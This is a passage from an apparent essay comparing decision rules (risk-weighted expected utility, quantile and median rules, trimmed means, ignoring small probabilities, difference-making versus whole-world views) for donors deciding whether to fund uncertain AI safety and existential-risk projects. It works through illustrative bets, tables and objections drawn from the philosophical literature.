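In response to a draft of the paper, Pettigrew said that only our choice of risk function has to be justifiable to others, since evidence can settle the probabilities and ethics can settle the values. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy people whose shared preference we had overruled. His objection undermines the appeal to future people's attitudes, but it doesn't help a donor who is risk-averse herself and thinks she is entitled to use her own attitude to risk.

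Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices can change who will exist. They imagine a parent deciding when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice, so the parent's choice turns out to be wrong either way.

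Their other reply works even for a donor who is risk-averse herself. If avoiding a miserable future matters most, she can work on preventing its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting probability from misery to a happy or middling future is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. Voluntary extinction would also require everyone to stop having children. More realistic routes to extinction, such as a great war or a rush to build advanced AI, could leave survivors in misery.

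This is a good answer to Pettigrew's conclusion as practical advice. But with the invented figures above, survival still scores below extinction, so a donor using r(p) = p² would have reason to fund work to prevent terrible futures ahead of work that only makes survival more likely.

### Objections to the rule itself

The example bet shows what giving up independence can mean. A donor who uses r(p) = p² is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 48% chance of great good (+100) and harm (−30) otherwise. Under independence, replacing the bet's 97% chance of no effect with that gamble would make no difference to her. But the new bet, with a 48.6% chance of great good and a 51.4% chance of harm, scores +0.70, so she accepts it. She rejects the original bet, even though it does harm only 1% of the time.

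Buchak replies that weighting outcomes by their probabilities is only one way to combine them, and that nothing makes it the only rational one. REU also keeps a weaker form of independence, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers only options that rank the possible events in the same order from worst to best. It doesn't cover the swap, because the swap replaces a safe middle outcome with large gains and losses. This explains the reversal but doesn't make it attractive. People who find the reversal absurd can count it as evidence for independence, just as the Allais choices are evidence against it.

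A second objection is that REU can make people avoid free information. Suppose someone offers to tell the person who prefers B to A whether the winning ticket is one of numbers 90 to 100 before she chooses. If it is, A gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She values that chance at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, compared with 1 for the certain million, so she will take A. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. Hearing the news therefore leaves her with the same prospects as choosing A at the start. She considers those prospects worse than B, so she would pay a small amount not to hear the news.

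Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report Buchak's answer that free information can be misleading. Here the news would lead the person to take a gamble that leaves her with nothing if ticket 100 wins. But they also describe a similar case that this answer doesn't cover. Two planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias (−100 each) and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias (+100 each). With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet scores −2, worse than extinction at 0. Humanity can end itself now, or wait and have an even chance of gaining the ability to end civilisation on the other planet too. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting could only give humanity an extra option that it would want to use. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon REU.

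The most widely discussed worry is about sequences of choices. Suppose the person in the Allais lottery starts with A and pays a small fee to swap it for B. She then learns whether the winning ticket is numbered 90 to 100. If it is, she pays another fee to swap back. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up with what A would have paid, minus the fees.

Buchak holds that we should evaluate whole sequences of choices rather than each choice alone. Someone who did that would foresee the later swaps and refuse to pay the first fee. She could instead pay it and resolve to keep B, but she would then have to turn down A when she had come to prefer it. A funder who reviews grants every year as new evidence arrives would face this problem often. Evaluating whole sequences can also make REU less cautious, because repeating a gamble reduces the overall risk, so a funder might reject the example bet on its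 own but accept it as one of many.

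## The case for judging by the median or another quantile

Expected utility and REU both depend on the size of each outcome. The example bet scores +1.7 or −0.56 because great good counts as +100 and harm as −30, and nobody measured either number. Someone who judges by a quantile doesn't need these numbers, because she looks only at the outcome at one position in the ranking from worst to best.

### Choosing by position

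Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a formal theory, which he published in a journal in 1988. A person picks a number α between 0 and 1 and keeps to it. The α-quantile of a bet is the smallest value t for which the chance of getting t or less is at least α. Of any two bets, she prefers the one with the higher α-quantile. The example bet has only three quantile values:

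| Quantile | Value |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | −30 |
| Above 1% and up to 98% | 0 |
| Above 98% | +100 |

Two older rules, judging a choice only by its worst possible outcome or only by its best, amount to using the lowest and highest quantiles, as Rostek (2010) explains in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*. Someone who followed the first rule would never invest or drive a car. Quantiles in between allow for more moderate attitudes, and Manski proved that people who use higher quantiles are more willing to take risks.

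Judging by a quantile is also almost the only rule available to someone who can rank outcomes but can't say how far apart they are. Their way of scoring bets shouldn't depend on which numbers they assign to the outcomes, as long as the numbers preserve the ranking. Take a bet with equal chances of 1, 2 and 9, which has a median of 2 and a mean of 4. Cubing the numbers keeps their order and gives 1, 8 and 729. The new median, 8, is the cube of the old one, but the new mean is 246, while the cube of the old mean is 64.

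Christopher Chambers proved in 2009 that only quantiles pass this test for every such change of numbers, provided that improving a bet's outcomes never lowers its score and that a technical limit on sudden jumps is met. In *One axiom to rule them all*, Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) showed that a slightly stricter form of the test makes both conditions unnecessary.

Rostek derived the rule from five axioms about a person's choices, and the same axioms yield the probabilities the person must have in mind. Under her central axiom, every option has a pivotal event. Changing what happens outside that event makes no difference to the person, as long as outcomes better than the pivotal one stay better and worse ones stay worse. For someone who uses the median, the pivotal event in the example bet is that the project has no effect. That person would value the bet the same if the great good were twice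 as great, or if the harm were human extinction.

Projects that unfold in stages need an extended version of the theory. According to *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025), Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao developed a model in 2019 in which a person's preferences stay consistent over time, and gave axioms for it in 2022. In their model, the value of each stage depends on a quantile of the value of the next.

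This consistency has a drawback, because quantiles don't obey the law of iterated expectations, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) points out. Unlike averages, medians calculated stage by stage needn't combine to give the overall median. Suppose a project is worth +100 if three steps all succeed and 0 otherwise, and each step has a 60% chance of success. All three succeed 21.6% of the time, so the median for the whole project is 0. But someone who works backwards through the stages would value it at +100, because the last step has a median of +100, so the second does too, and so does the first. An applicant could therefore get the same score for almost any long shot by dividing it into enough likely steps.

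A person who looks only at the whole project avoids that trap, but she values the project at 0 today and will value it at +100 once two steps have succeeded. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) mentions that when preferences shift in this way, a person who decides one step at a time can end up with a plan that is worse than another she could have followed.

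### What makes the median attractive

A donor may be sure that a takeover by a group of humans would be worse than a wasted grant and better than extinction, yet have no idea how many wasted grants would be as bad as one takeover. The donor would need that number to calculate a bet's expected value, but could judge the bet by its median or another quantile with only the ranking.

The median also avoids the worst estimation problems. A funder doesn't need to know whether the example bet's chance of success is 2% or 0.2%, because the median is 0 either way. It would have stayed at 0 throughout Rethink Priorities' simulations, in which the average kept changing sign.

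A median exists even where an average doesn't, as Manski and Mullahy (2025) point out in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* for outcomes with extreme tails. The Pasadena game, for instance, has no expected value, but its median is +2, because its losses have a combined probability of one third and its smallest gain, +2, has a probability of one half. Someone who uses the median can therefore compare the game with other options. She also easily avoids fanaticism, because the size of a one-in-a-billion prize doesn't affect the median.

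Stuart Armstrong's *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) offers a more practical argument. Someone who maximises the median "will expect to win", because her chosen option has at least an even chance of matching or beating its median, whereas someone who maximises the mean may expect to lose. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand, a median maximiser would choose the certain life, which turns out better 99% of the time.

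Armstrong himself raised a case that is awkward for judging by the median, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose each trip without a seatbelt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death the belt would prevent, and a person makes 30,000 trips in her life. If she never buckles up, she has about a 26% chance of dying this way. The median outcome is that she survives without the inconvenience of a belt, so the median favours not wearing one.

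His reply is that nobody makes this choice in isolation. People also decide whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke and how close to walk to a cliff edge. Suppose a lifetime includes 300,000 such choices, each with the same small risk. Someone who took no precautions would have a 95% chance of dying from one of them, so her median outcome would be death. To bring the risk just below 50%, she would have to take precautions about 231,000 times. She would then behave much like someone who maximises expected utility, and counting the risk of injury would make her more careful still.

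She also accepts almost a 50% chance of an avoidable death, as Armstrong acknowledges. A reader replied to his post with a policy that leads to one pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If the three are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony, so judging by the median favors the policy over having no pony. Armstrong concedes that some rare outcomes may be so good or bad that they ought to count even though the median leaves them out. He suggests adding imaginary choices to a person's list until those outcomes count, but deciding how many to add would require someone to judge how good or bad the outcomes are, which the median was meant to avoid.

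### The tie at zero

Armstrong argues against choosing options that usually lose. The example bet usually does nothing, as does keeping the money, so the advice to choose what will probably win doesn't favour either.

The same tie arises for any effort with less than a 50% chance of helping and less than a 50% chance of harming, because the halfway point then falls on "no effect". All of these bets have a median of 0:

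- the example bet
- a 49% chance of +100, with no chance of harm
- a 49% chance of −1,000,000, with no chance of good

Someone who judges by the median values all three the same as doing nothing. She also values nearly all the projects in the field equally if Wiblin is right that almost all AI safety work will probably make no difference.

Manski wrote in 1986 that the groups of options that tie under his rule are "too large", because one option can be obviously better than another and still tie with it. Removing the example bet's 1% chance of harm would clearly improve it, but its median would stay at 0. He suggested that people might treat tied options as unranked rather than equally good. Rostek advises against using quantiles at all where the spread of outcomes matters, and the spread is most of what a funder of safety projects has to think about.

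The tie also depends on what the listed outcomes are. In the example bet, they are the changes a project makes. Manski and Mullahy instead compare quantiles of the outcomes under each policy, which generally gives a different answer from taking a quantile of the difference in outcomes.

### Moving away from the middle

A funder could break the tie by using another quantile. Anyone who uses a quantile above 98% takes the example bet, since its value there is +100. Anyone who uses 1% or lower turns it down, and everyone else is indifferent. Because the answer depends on the quantile, that choice needs its own justification.

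Manski describes a quantile as the best single prediction of a bet's outcome for someone with a particular view of how bad overestimates are compared with underestimates. The median is the best prediction for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. To use a quantile above 98%, a funder has to think that underestimating a bet is more than 49 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. To use the 1% quantile, she has to think that overestimating it is 99 times as bad as underestimating it.

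Either choice of quantile leads to poor decisions in other cases. Someone who uses the 98.5% quantile would accept a 98% chance of −30 to get a 2% chance of +100. Someone who uses the 1% quantile would refuse a 99% chance of great good because of a 1% chance of the slightest harm, yet would accept a 0.9% chance of extinction if the project otherwise did a tiny amount of good.

Manski found no compelling theoretical reason to treat the median as the neutral choice. Fadina and colleagues found a property that distinguishes it, at least for distributions without gaps. If every gain became an equal loss and vice versa, the median would change sign but keep its size. No other quantile does this for every distribution. Someone who wants to treat gains and losses alike therefore has a reason to choose the median, but the median can't rank these projects.

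Manski also studied a related rule that scores a bet by its chance of beating a fixed target. If the target is 0, the example bet has a 2% chance of beating it and doing nothing has no chance, so the bet wins. If the target is just below 0, which makes the aim to avoid harm, the bet beats it 99% of the time and doing nothing always beats it, so doing nothing wins. A funder who uses this rule has to justify the target instead of the quantile.

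### Breaking the tie

Manski himself proposed using a sequence of quantiles to break ties. If two options tie on the first quantile, the person compares them on the second, and so on. According to Manski and Mullahy, this ensures that an option that is at least as good at every quantile, and better at some, ranks higher. The rule would favour the version of the example bet without the harm.

For most bets, though, the order of the list determines the decision. A funder who checks the 99% quantile straight after the median takes the example bet, and one who checks the 1% quantile next turns it down. She could treat both sides alike by moving outwards from the median in small steps, first to 50.5% and 49.5%, then to 51% and 49%. The first nonzero value she meets is +100, at 98.5%, so she takes the bet. She would do the same however bad the harm was, because she would still meet the +100 first.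 With small enough steps, this method favours any bet where good is more likely than harm, including one with 51/49 odds where the harm would be a thousand times as large as the good.

Expected value would be a more sensible tie-breaker because it accounts for the size of outcomes. But if almost every safety project ties at 0, the funder would be making almost every decision by expected value.

Another repair is to exclude the cases where nothing happens and take the median of the rest. When the example bet has an effect, it does good two times out of three, so its median given some effect is +100. A funder can use this median to see whether a project is more likely to help or harm. But the median doesn't reflect the chance of having any effect, so a project with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering can also score +100. Small changes in the odds can also change the score greatly. If the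 good and harm are equally large, a project with 51/49 odds of doing good scores +100 and one with 49/51 odds scores −100. Karnofsky's "50+ε%" is just above the 50% point where the score changes sign.

Multiplying by the chance of an effect fixes the first fault. The example bet then scores 0.03 × 100 = +3, compared with an expected value of +1.7. The extra 1.3 comes from counting the harmful cases as if they had done great good.

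The funder must also define what counts as an effect. Most projects at least change how a few people spend their time. If she counts such small changes, the median outcome given some effect will again be close to 0.

### Cutting off the extremes

A trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. The funder removes an equal share of probability from each end of the line and averages what is left. If she cuts 1% from each end of the example bet, all of the harm goes and half of the great good stays:

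(0.97 × 0 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.98 ≈ +1.02

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a variant. Instead of removing the extreme values, he replaces each with the nearest value that survives the cut. The two methods treat the example bet quite differently:

| Share cut from each end | Trimmed mean | Pruss's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.70 | +1.70 |
| 0.5% | +1.36 | +1.70 |
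| 1% | +1.02 | +2.00 |
| 1.5% | +0.52 | +2.00 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

With a 1% cut, Pruss's version scores the bet above its expected value, because it turns the harm into "no effect" and leaves the great good unchanged. Pruss has smaller cuts in mind, of less than 0.5% at each end, which don't change the example bet.

Trimming helps when estimates are unreliable, because a funder who cuts 1% from each end no longer has to know whether the great good is worth 100 or 100,000 in the most extreme cases. But equal cuts don't treat good and harm equally when one is rarer than the other. The example bet's harm falls entirely within the bottom 1%, so the trimmed mean would still be +1.02 if the harm were −10,000, which would make the expected value −98. Trimming will therefore tend to leave out the rare backfires that worry people about AI safety projects. It also gives most small donations a score of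 0, because their chance of deciding anything is far below 0.5%.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith took a milder view in 2014, holding that a rational person may do this but doesn't have to. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and collects the thresholds that people have suggested:

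- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, from a similar comparison of death rates.
- Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row.

None of these thresholds affects the example bet, whose smallest probability is 1%, so someone who adopted any of them would still take it for its expected value of +1.7. The thresholds matter for a small donor whose gift has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Buffon would ignore that chance, but Monton wouldn't. A threshold would have to be above 2% for the example bet's value to drop to 0, and few people would ignore a 2% chance of dying.

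Kosonen examines several ways to make the idea precise and finds serious faults in all of them. The simplest is to ignore each outcome whose probability is below the threshold. But describing outcomes more finely makes each one less probable. "Extinction from an asteroid this century" might be above the threshold while "extinction from an asteroid between one and two o'clock on a certain afternoon" is below it. If the century's risk were divided into such hours, all of it would be ignored. Grouping outcomes by their utility reduces this problem.

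The simple version can also favour the worse of two options. In one of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is 3% and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100:

| Option | $10 | $100 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–50 | 51 | 52–100 |
| B | 1–49 | 50 and 51 | 52–100 |

B pays at least as much as A whatever the number, and more if it is 50. But the chance of winning the $100 prize is below the threshold in both options. If we exclude the outcomes that pay $100, A has a 50 in 99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B has a 49 in 98 chance, worth $5. Someone who ignores the $100 prize therefore picks A.

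A better version, which Kosonen calls Tail Discounting, is a trimmed mean that ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution and uses expected utility to break ties. It avoids both of these faults, but it violates independence in an alarming way. Suppose the cut is 1% at each end, and a person will get $1 unless a 2% event happens. She must choose in advance whether, in that event, she gets nothing or a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million. The coin toss makes her overall chance of the huge loss exactly 1%, so she ignores the loss and prefers the coin toss for its slightly better chance of $1, and she would do the same if the loss were $1 billion.

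If the 2% event happened, she would face an even chance of losing $1 million and would want to swap the coin toss for a certain $0. Knowing this in advance, she would pay a fee to prevent the swap, although she could keep the coin toss for free by refusing to swap. She could instead resolve to refuse the swap, but then, if the event happened, she would have to go through with a $1 million coin toss that no sensible person would accept.

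Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore small risks don't care whether those risks get smaller. A funder who ignores risks below 1% would see no benefit in redesigning a project to cut its chance of causing a disaster from 0.9% to one in a million.

Small probabilities can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Pruss would apply his cut to a whole policy instead of to each decision, so that a small chance still counts if it comes up often enough. That would help someone who faces the same kind of choice many times, but each operator chooses only once, so the operators would have to treat everyone's choices as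 a single policy.

### Medians of expert opinion

Funders sometimes use a median for a different purpose, to combine the views of several experts. Kosonen cites a 2018 paper in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 5%. That figure is the median of experts' opinions rather than of possible outcomes, so someone who maximises expected value can use it without giving up that rule.

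Suppose five advisers estimate the expected value of the example bet as +3, +2, +1.7, +0.5 and −40. A funder who relies on the median estimate, +1.7, takes the bet, while one who relies on the average, about −6.6, turns it down. The median is the better summary if the fifth adviser misplaced a decimal point, but it discards the most useful estimate if that adviser is the only one who has noticed how the project could backfire. The median estimate is different from the median outcome, which all five advisers could agree is 0 because the project will most likely do nothing.

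The funder also has to be careful about what she takes the median of. Suppose three advisers estimate a project's expected benefit and expected harm separately:

| Adviser | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Subtracting the median harm from the median benefit gives +1, but the median of the net figures is −1, because medians don't add up the way averages do. Two of the three advisers think the project does more harm than good, but a funder who took the median of each column before subtracting would still approve it.

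## Does the rule apply to the whole world or to the difference one makes

Most people who fund AI safety think humanity could face a disaster if nobody acts, so for them doing nothing is a gamble too. A cautious person might therefore want to make disaster less likely, even though doing nothing looks like the safe choice with r(p) = p², where it scores 0 and the example bet scores −0.56.

Her answer depends on what she counts as an outcome. On the state-of-the-world view, an outcome is how good the whole world turns out to be, including the parts she can't influence. On the difference-making view, an outcome is the change her project makes, with doing nothing set at zero. The −0.56 is a score on the difference-making view.

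### The same caution, opposite answers

Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of survival is 0.90 (all invented figures). If the example bet succeeds, it raises that chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 on average. If it does harm, it lowers the chance by 3 points, which costs 30. Taking the bet therefore changes the overall chance of survival to:

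(0.97 × 0.90) + (0.02 × 1.00) + (0.01 × 0.87) = 0.9017

The world's REU is the square of that chance times 1,000. It rises from 810 to about 813.1.

| Rule | World without the bet | World with the bet | Change in the world's score | Score for the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 900 | 901.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 810 | 813.1 | +3.1 | −0.56 |
| Median | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

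The bet's expected value is the same whether one considers the whole world or only the difference one makes, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages. Its REU can differ between the two. A cautious person who considers the whole world values the bet at nearly twice its expected value, while an equally cautious person who considers only the difference she makes turns it down.

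Home insurance works similarly. Most people who buy it never make a large claim, so the policy on its own is a gamble that usually loses the premium. Someone who looked only at the difference the policy made would think buying it was riskier than keeping the money. People buy it because they look at their total wealth, and the policy pays out when they would otherwise be ruined.

The size of the boost depends on how likely survival already is. With r(p) = p², a small rise in the chance of survival counts for about 2p times its expected value, where p is the initial chance. At p = 0.90, that is 1.8 times. The boost disappears at 0.50, and below that the rise counts for less than its expected value, because a cautious person gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. If the chance of survival were only 0.20, the bet would add about 0.68 to the world's REU instead of 3.1.

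But the gain never becomes a loss, since raising the chance of survival also raises its square. For the same reason, a cautious person who takes the state-of-the-world view ranks projects that affect only survival in the same order as someone who maximises expected value, however likely each project is to do nothing.

Projects that make a good future even better fare worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction (value 0), an 80% chance of an ordinary future (1,000) and a 10% chance of a flourishing one (2,000). The world's REU is then 820. Moving one percentage point from extinction to the ordinary future adds 18.1 to the REU, but moving one from the ordinary future to the flourishing one adds only 2.1. Both changes raise expected value by 10. If survival could lead to a miserable future, giving extra weight to bad outcomes can even count against preventing extinction, as Pettigrew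 argued.

The bet almost never changes the median on either view. Survival is the median outcome whether its chance is 90% or 90.17%. If the chance had started at 49.9%, the same rise of 0.17 percentage points would have moved the median from 0 to 1,000.

### Testing both views on charities

Laura Duffy applied both views to nine charitable projects in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). They included malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two projects to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe), one conservative and one risky. The risky project had a higher expected value than the conservative one, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled each of these two projects twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000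 to 100,000 years.

Besides expected value, Duffy used four rules:

- REU on the world covers eight possible states, which depend on whether hens and shrimp can suffer and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future.
- Difference-making REU, which she developed with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, ranks the changes a project might make. A project gets credit only for preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
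- Weighted linear utility, which she took from Bottomley and Williamson's *Rational risk-aversion* (2023), gives an outcome more weight the worse it is.
- Expected difference made gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one was coming. Duffy didn't know how much each project would change that probability, so she made many estimates and gave the worst of them extra weight.

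The example bet scores about the same whether credit goes to prevented catastrophes or to changes in probability. If only actual catastrophes count, the bet has a 0.2% chance of preventing extinction (+1,000) and a 0.03% chance of causing it (−1,000). With r(p) = p², it then scores about −0.60, compared with −0.56 earlier.

Weighted linear utility needs a formula of its own:

value = sum of (probability × weight × utility) ÷ sum of (probability × weight)

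Suppose "no effect" has a weight of 1, great good a weight of ½ and harm a weight of 2. The weighted probabilities happen to add up to 1, so the example bet scores:

(0.02 × ½ × 100) + (0.01 × 2 × −30) = +0.4

With weights of ⅓ and 3 instead, it scores about −0.23.

Weighted linear utility treats rare, enormous harms differently from REU. A 0.01% chance of −3,000 and a 1% chance of −30 have the same expected loss, and under REU with r(p) = p² each lowers the score by about 0.6. Weighted linear utility gives the harm of −3,000 a larger weight, so it lowers the score more, which matters for projects whose worst result is a catastrophe.

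Theorists disagree about whether weighted linear utility should include the rest of the world. Duffy left it out because she thought the world's total utility was too hard to estimate. If she had applied the rule to the whole world in the survival example, it would have favoured the bet whatever positive weights she chose, because the score always rises with the chance of survival.

Her scores give the order of magnitude of the value per $1,000 spent. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000 units. For expected value, the units are years of healthy life. The columns use different units, so only the signs and the rankings within each column can be compared across columns. The difference-making REU and world REU columns assume moderate risk aversion, and the column for expected difference made uses the milder of her two levels of caution.

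| Project | Expected value | Difference-making REU | Expected difference made | REU on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-term | 5 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| Conservative, long-term | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, near-term | 3 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conservative, near-term | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-term risky project ranks first under expected value and under REU applied to the world, but last under difference-making REU. Weighted linear utility also puts it at −5. The conservative project is safer, but it too falls below zero under difference-making REU. It does better when lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as an achievement, and it stays at 4 even under Duffy's stronger level of caution about uncertain estimates, where the long-term risky project drops to −5.

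Even a little caution produces these negative scores. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Duffy found that, under difference-making REU, a donor who requires at least a 3% chance to take that gamble would reject every existential-risk project in the study. If her risk function is a power of p, it is about r(p) = p^1.3. A donor with r(p) = p² would require a 10% chance.

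Difference-making caution can also lower the value of work unrelated to catastrophes. Duffy also modelled a campaign for road safety laws that had about a 24% chance of succeeding and roughly the same expected value as malaria nets. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut the campaign's value relative to the nets by at least half.

In the companion study, with its twelve scenarios for reducing extinction risk, Duffy counted only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of those $100 million projects show how much reliability matters:

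| | Reliable project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 90% | 55% |
| Healthy years gained per $1,000, on average | 188 | 806 |
| Difference-making REU at the 3% threshold | about +2 | about −500 |

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) favoured the long shot when applied to the whole world, as expected value did. According to Rethink Priorities, all twelve scenarios in the companion study had a positive REU for the whole world when Duffy added no aversion to uncertain probabilities. When REU was applied to the difference one makes, eight of the twelve had a negative REU at the 3% threshold.

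### How far to trust the scores

Duffy guessed many of the inputs. She also compared one-time donations to a single cause, so her results don't cover donors who divide their money between causes or give every year. She assumed that each extra dollar achieves as much as the first, and she left out the effects of one cause on another.

Some of her assumptions favour existential-risk work. In the companion study, every such project had a positive expected value, and even the long shots had a 20% chance of some effect, compared with the placeholder figure of 2.7% behind the example bet. If the chance of success were lower and the chance of harm stayed the same, the difference-making scores would be worse.

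*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that included both studies, argues against using risk-averse rules at all, because they lead to some plainly bad decisions and don't prevent fanaticism. The reviewer would instead give each theory a credence and average their recommendations. Because the reviewer finds expected value the most convincing theory, a large enough payoff from reducing existential risk would then outweigh everything else. But Duffy's difference-making rules give the same projects enormous negative scores, in different units from expected value. Averaging the theories therefore requires an exchange rate between them, and the result could depend heavily on which rate the reviewer picked.

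The reviewer's other complaint is that the series dealt with existential-risk reduction in general instead of particular projects. Preventing extinction this decade achieves less if humanity dies out in the next. Influencing which values the first very powerful AI systems lock in might have irreversible effects, though the reviewer calls this speculative. The reviewer also mentions an estimate by Arvo Muñoz Morán, another contributor to the series, that the effects of existential-risk work are unlikely to last more than 50 years. Duffy's shortest range starts at 100 years, so even her near-term projects may look better than they should under expected value.

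These doubts affect the sizes of the scores more than the disagreement between the two views. The views disagree about the example bet in the same way without any assumptions about hens or future centuries, as long as the bet has a small chance of success and a real chance of harm, and the world is already at risk.

Rethink Priorities launched a fund in 2026 that builds on this research and passes donations to other funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The organisation's *2025 results* lists more work on comparing causes and on benchmarking AI risk attitudes among its priorities for 2026.

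### The case against caution about one's own difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that being averse to risk in the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. They don't object to maximising the expected difference one makes, since that leads to the same choice of projects as maximising the expected value of the world.

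One of their cases shows that the two aims can conflict even without uncertainty. Jon hears of a landslide in a nearby town. If it is severe, he can save six people, but fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he can save two, and one will die. If he wants above all to make a large difference, he will hope the landslide is severe. An AI safety researcher who hoped the danger was real, so that her career would matter, would be making the same mistake. Jon's wish is harmless because he can't choose the landslide and will help either way.

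Under uncertainty, the same desire can change what people do. Greaves and colleagues describe a coin toss that determines how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who is cautious about the difference she makes prefers A as long as x is small. If she weights probabilities by r(p) = p², for example, she values A at 10 and B at 0.25 × (20 + x), so she prefers A when x is below 20.

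But B is better for the world. A leaves it at either 10 or 20 with equal chances, and B leaves it at either 10 or 20 + x with equal chances. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some, a relation called stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues think nobody who cares only about how good the world is could prefer A.

In the survival example, taking the bet raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.17% and changes nothing else, so the world with the bet stochastically dominates the world without it. A donor who refuses because of the −0.56 accepts a higher chance of extinction to make sure her money doesn't cause it.

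Their other main argument is about people acting together. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work, but nobody knows which. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life. With r(p) = p², each values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 0.25 × 4 = 1, so both choose the safe one. Together they do 3 lives' worth of good, but they would certainly have saved four lives if both had taken the risk. Two AI safety funders could be in this position if their risky options were rival technical approaches, one of which had to be right.

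Greaves and colleagues prove that when people share the same values and probabilities and maximise expected utility, none of them has a reason to abandon the best combined plan, provided each expects the others to stick to it. Rio and Renzo do have a reason to abandon it, because each prefers the safe project whatever the other does.

Greaves and colleagues admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because two people who care only about the world can also end up with a result that is certainly worse than another they could have had, if one is more cautious than the other. They suggest that one of the two may have the wrong degree of caution, or that the two have merely failed to coordinate their attitudes. Rio and Renzo, by contrast, have identical attitudes and still do badly. The objection from stochastic dominance seems stronger, because it applies to a single donor, whatever anyone else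 does.

### What a cautious donor can reply

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who want to make a difference really want a meaningful life. Someone who pays for bednets can think of the children she probably saved, whereas someone who funds work against extinction will almost certainly find that her money achieved nothing. They don't call the wish for meaning immoral, since benevolence isn't the only thing that matters, but they think it makes little sense to seek meaning through benevolence and then choose what is worse for the world.

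A donor can give a better reply by appealing to responsibility. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and a donor whose project sets off a catastrophe has caused harm that a donor who funded nothing hasn't. This gives her a moral reason to care about her own effects that doesn't depend on wanting to be a hero.

Responsibility for harm, however, supports only part of what difference-making REU does. It is a reason to give harm extra weight, but not to shrink the value of a 2% chance of success from 2 to 0.04. A donor who counts the harm double and the success in full scores the example bet at 2 − 0.6 = +1.4 and takes it. She would have to give the harm nearly seven times its normal weight to refuse the bet.

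Her reply is much stronger under Karnofsky's odds. If the 3% chance of an effect is split 51/49 between good and harm of equal size, she will refuse if she counts harm just 5% more heavily than good. With that weighting, she can turn down most projects that are almost as likely to do harm as good and still fund long shots that are unlikely to backfire.

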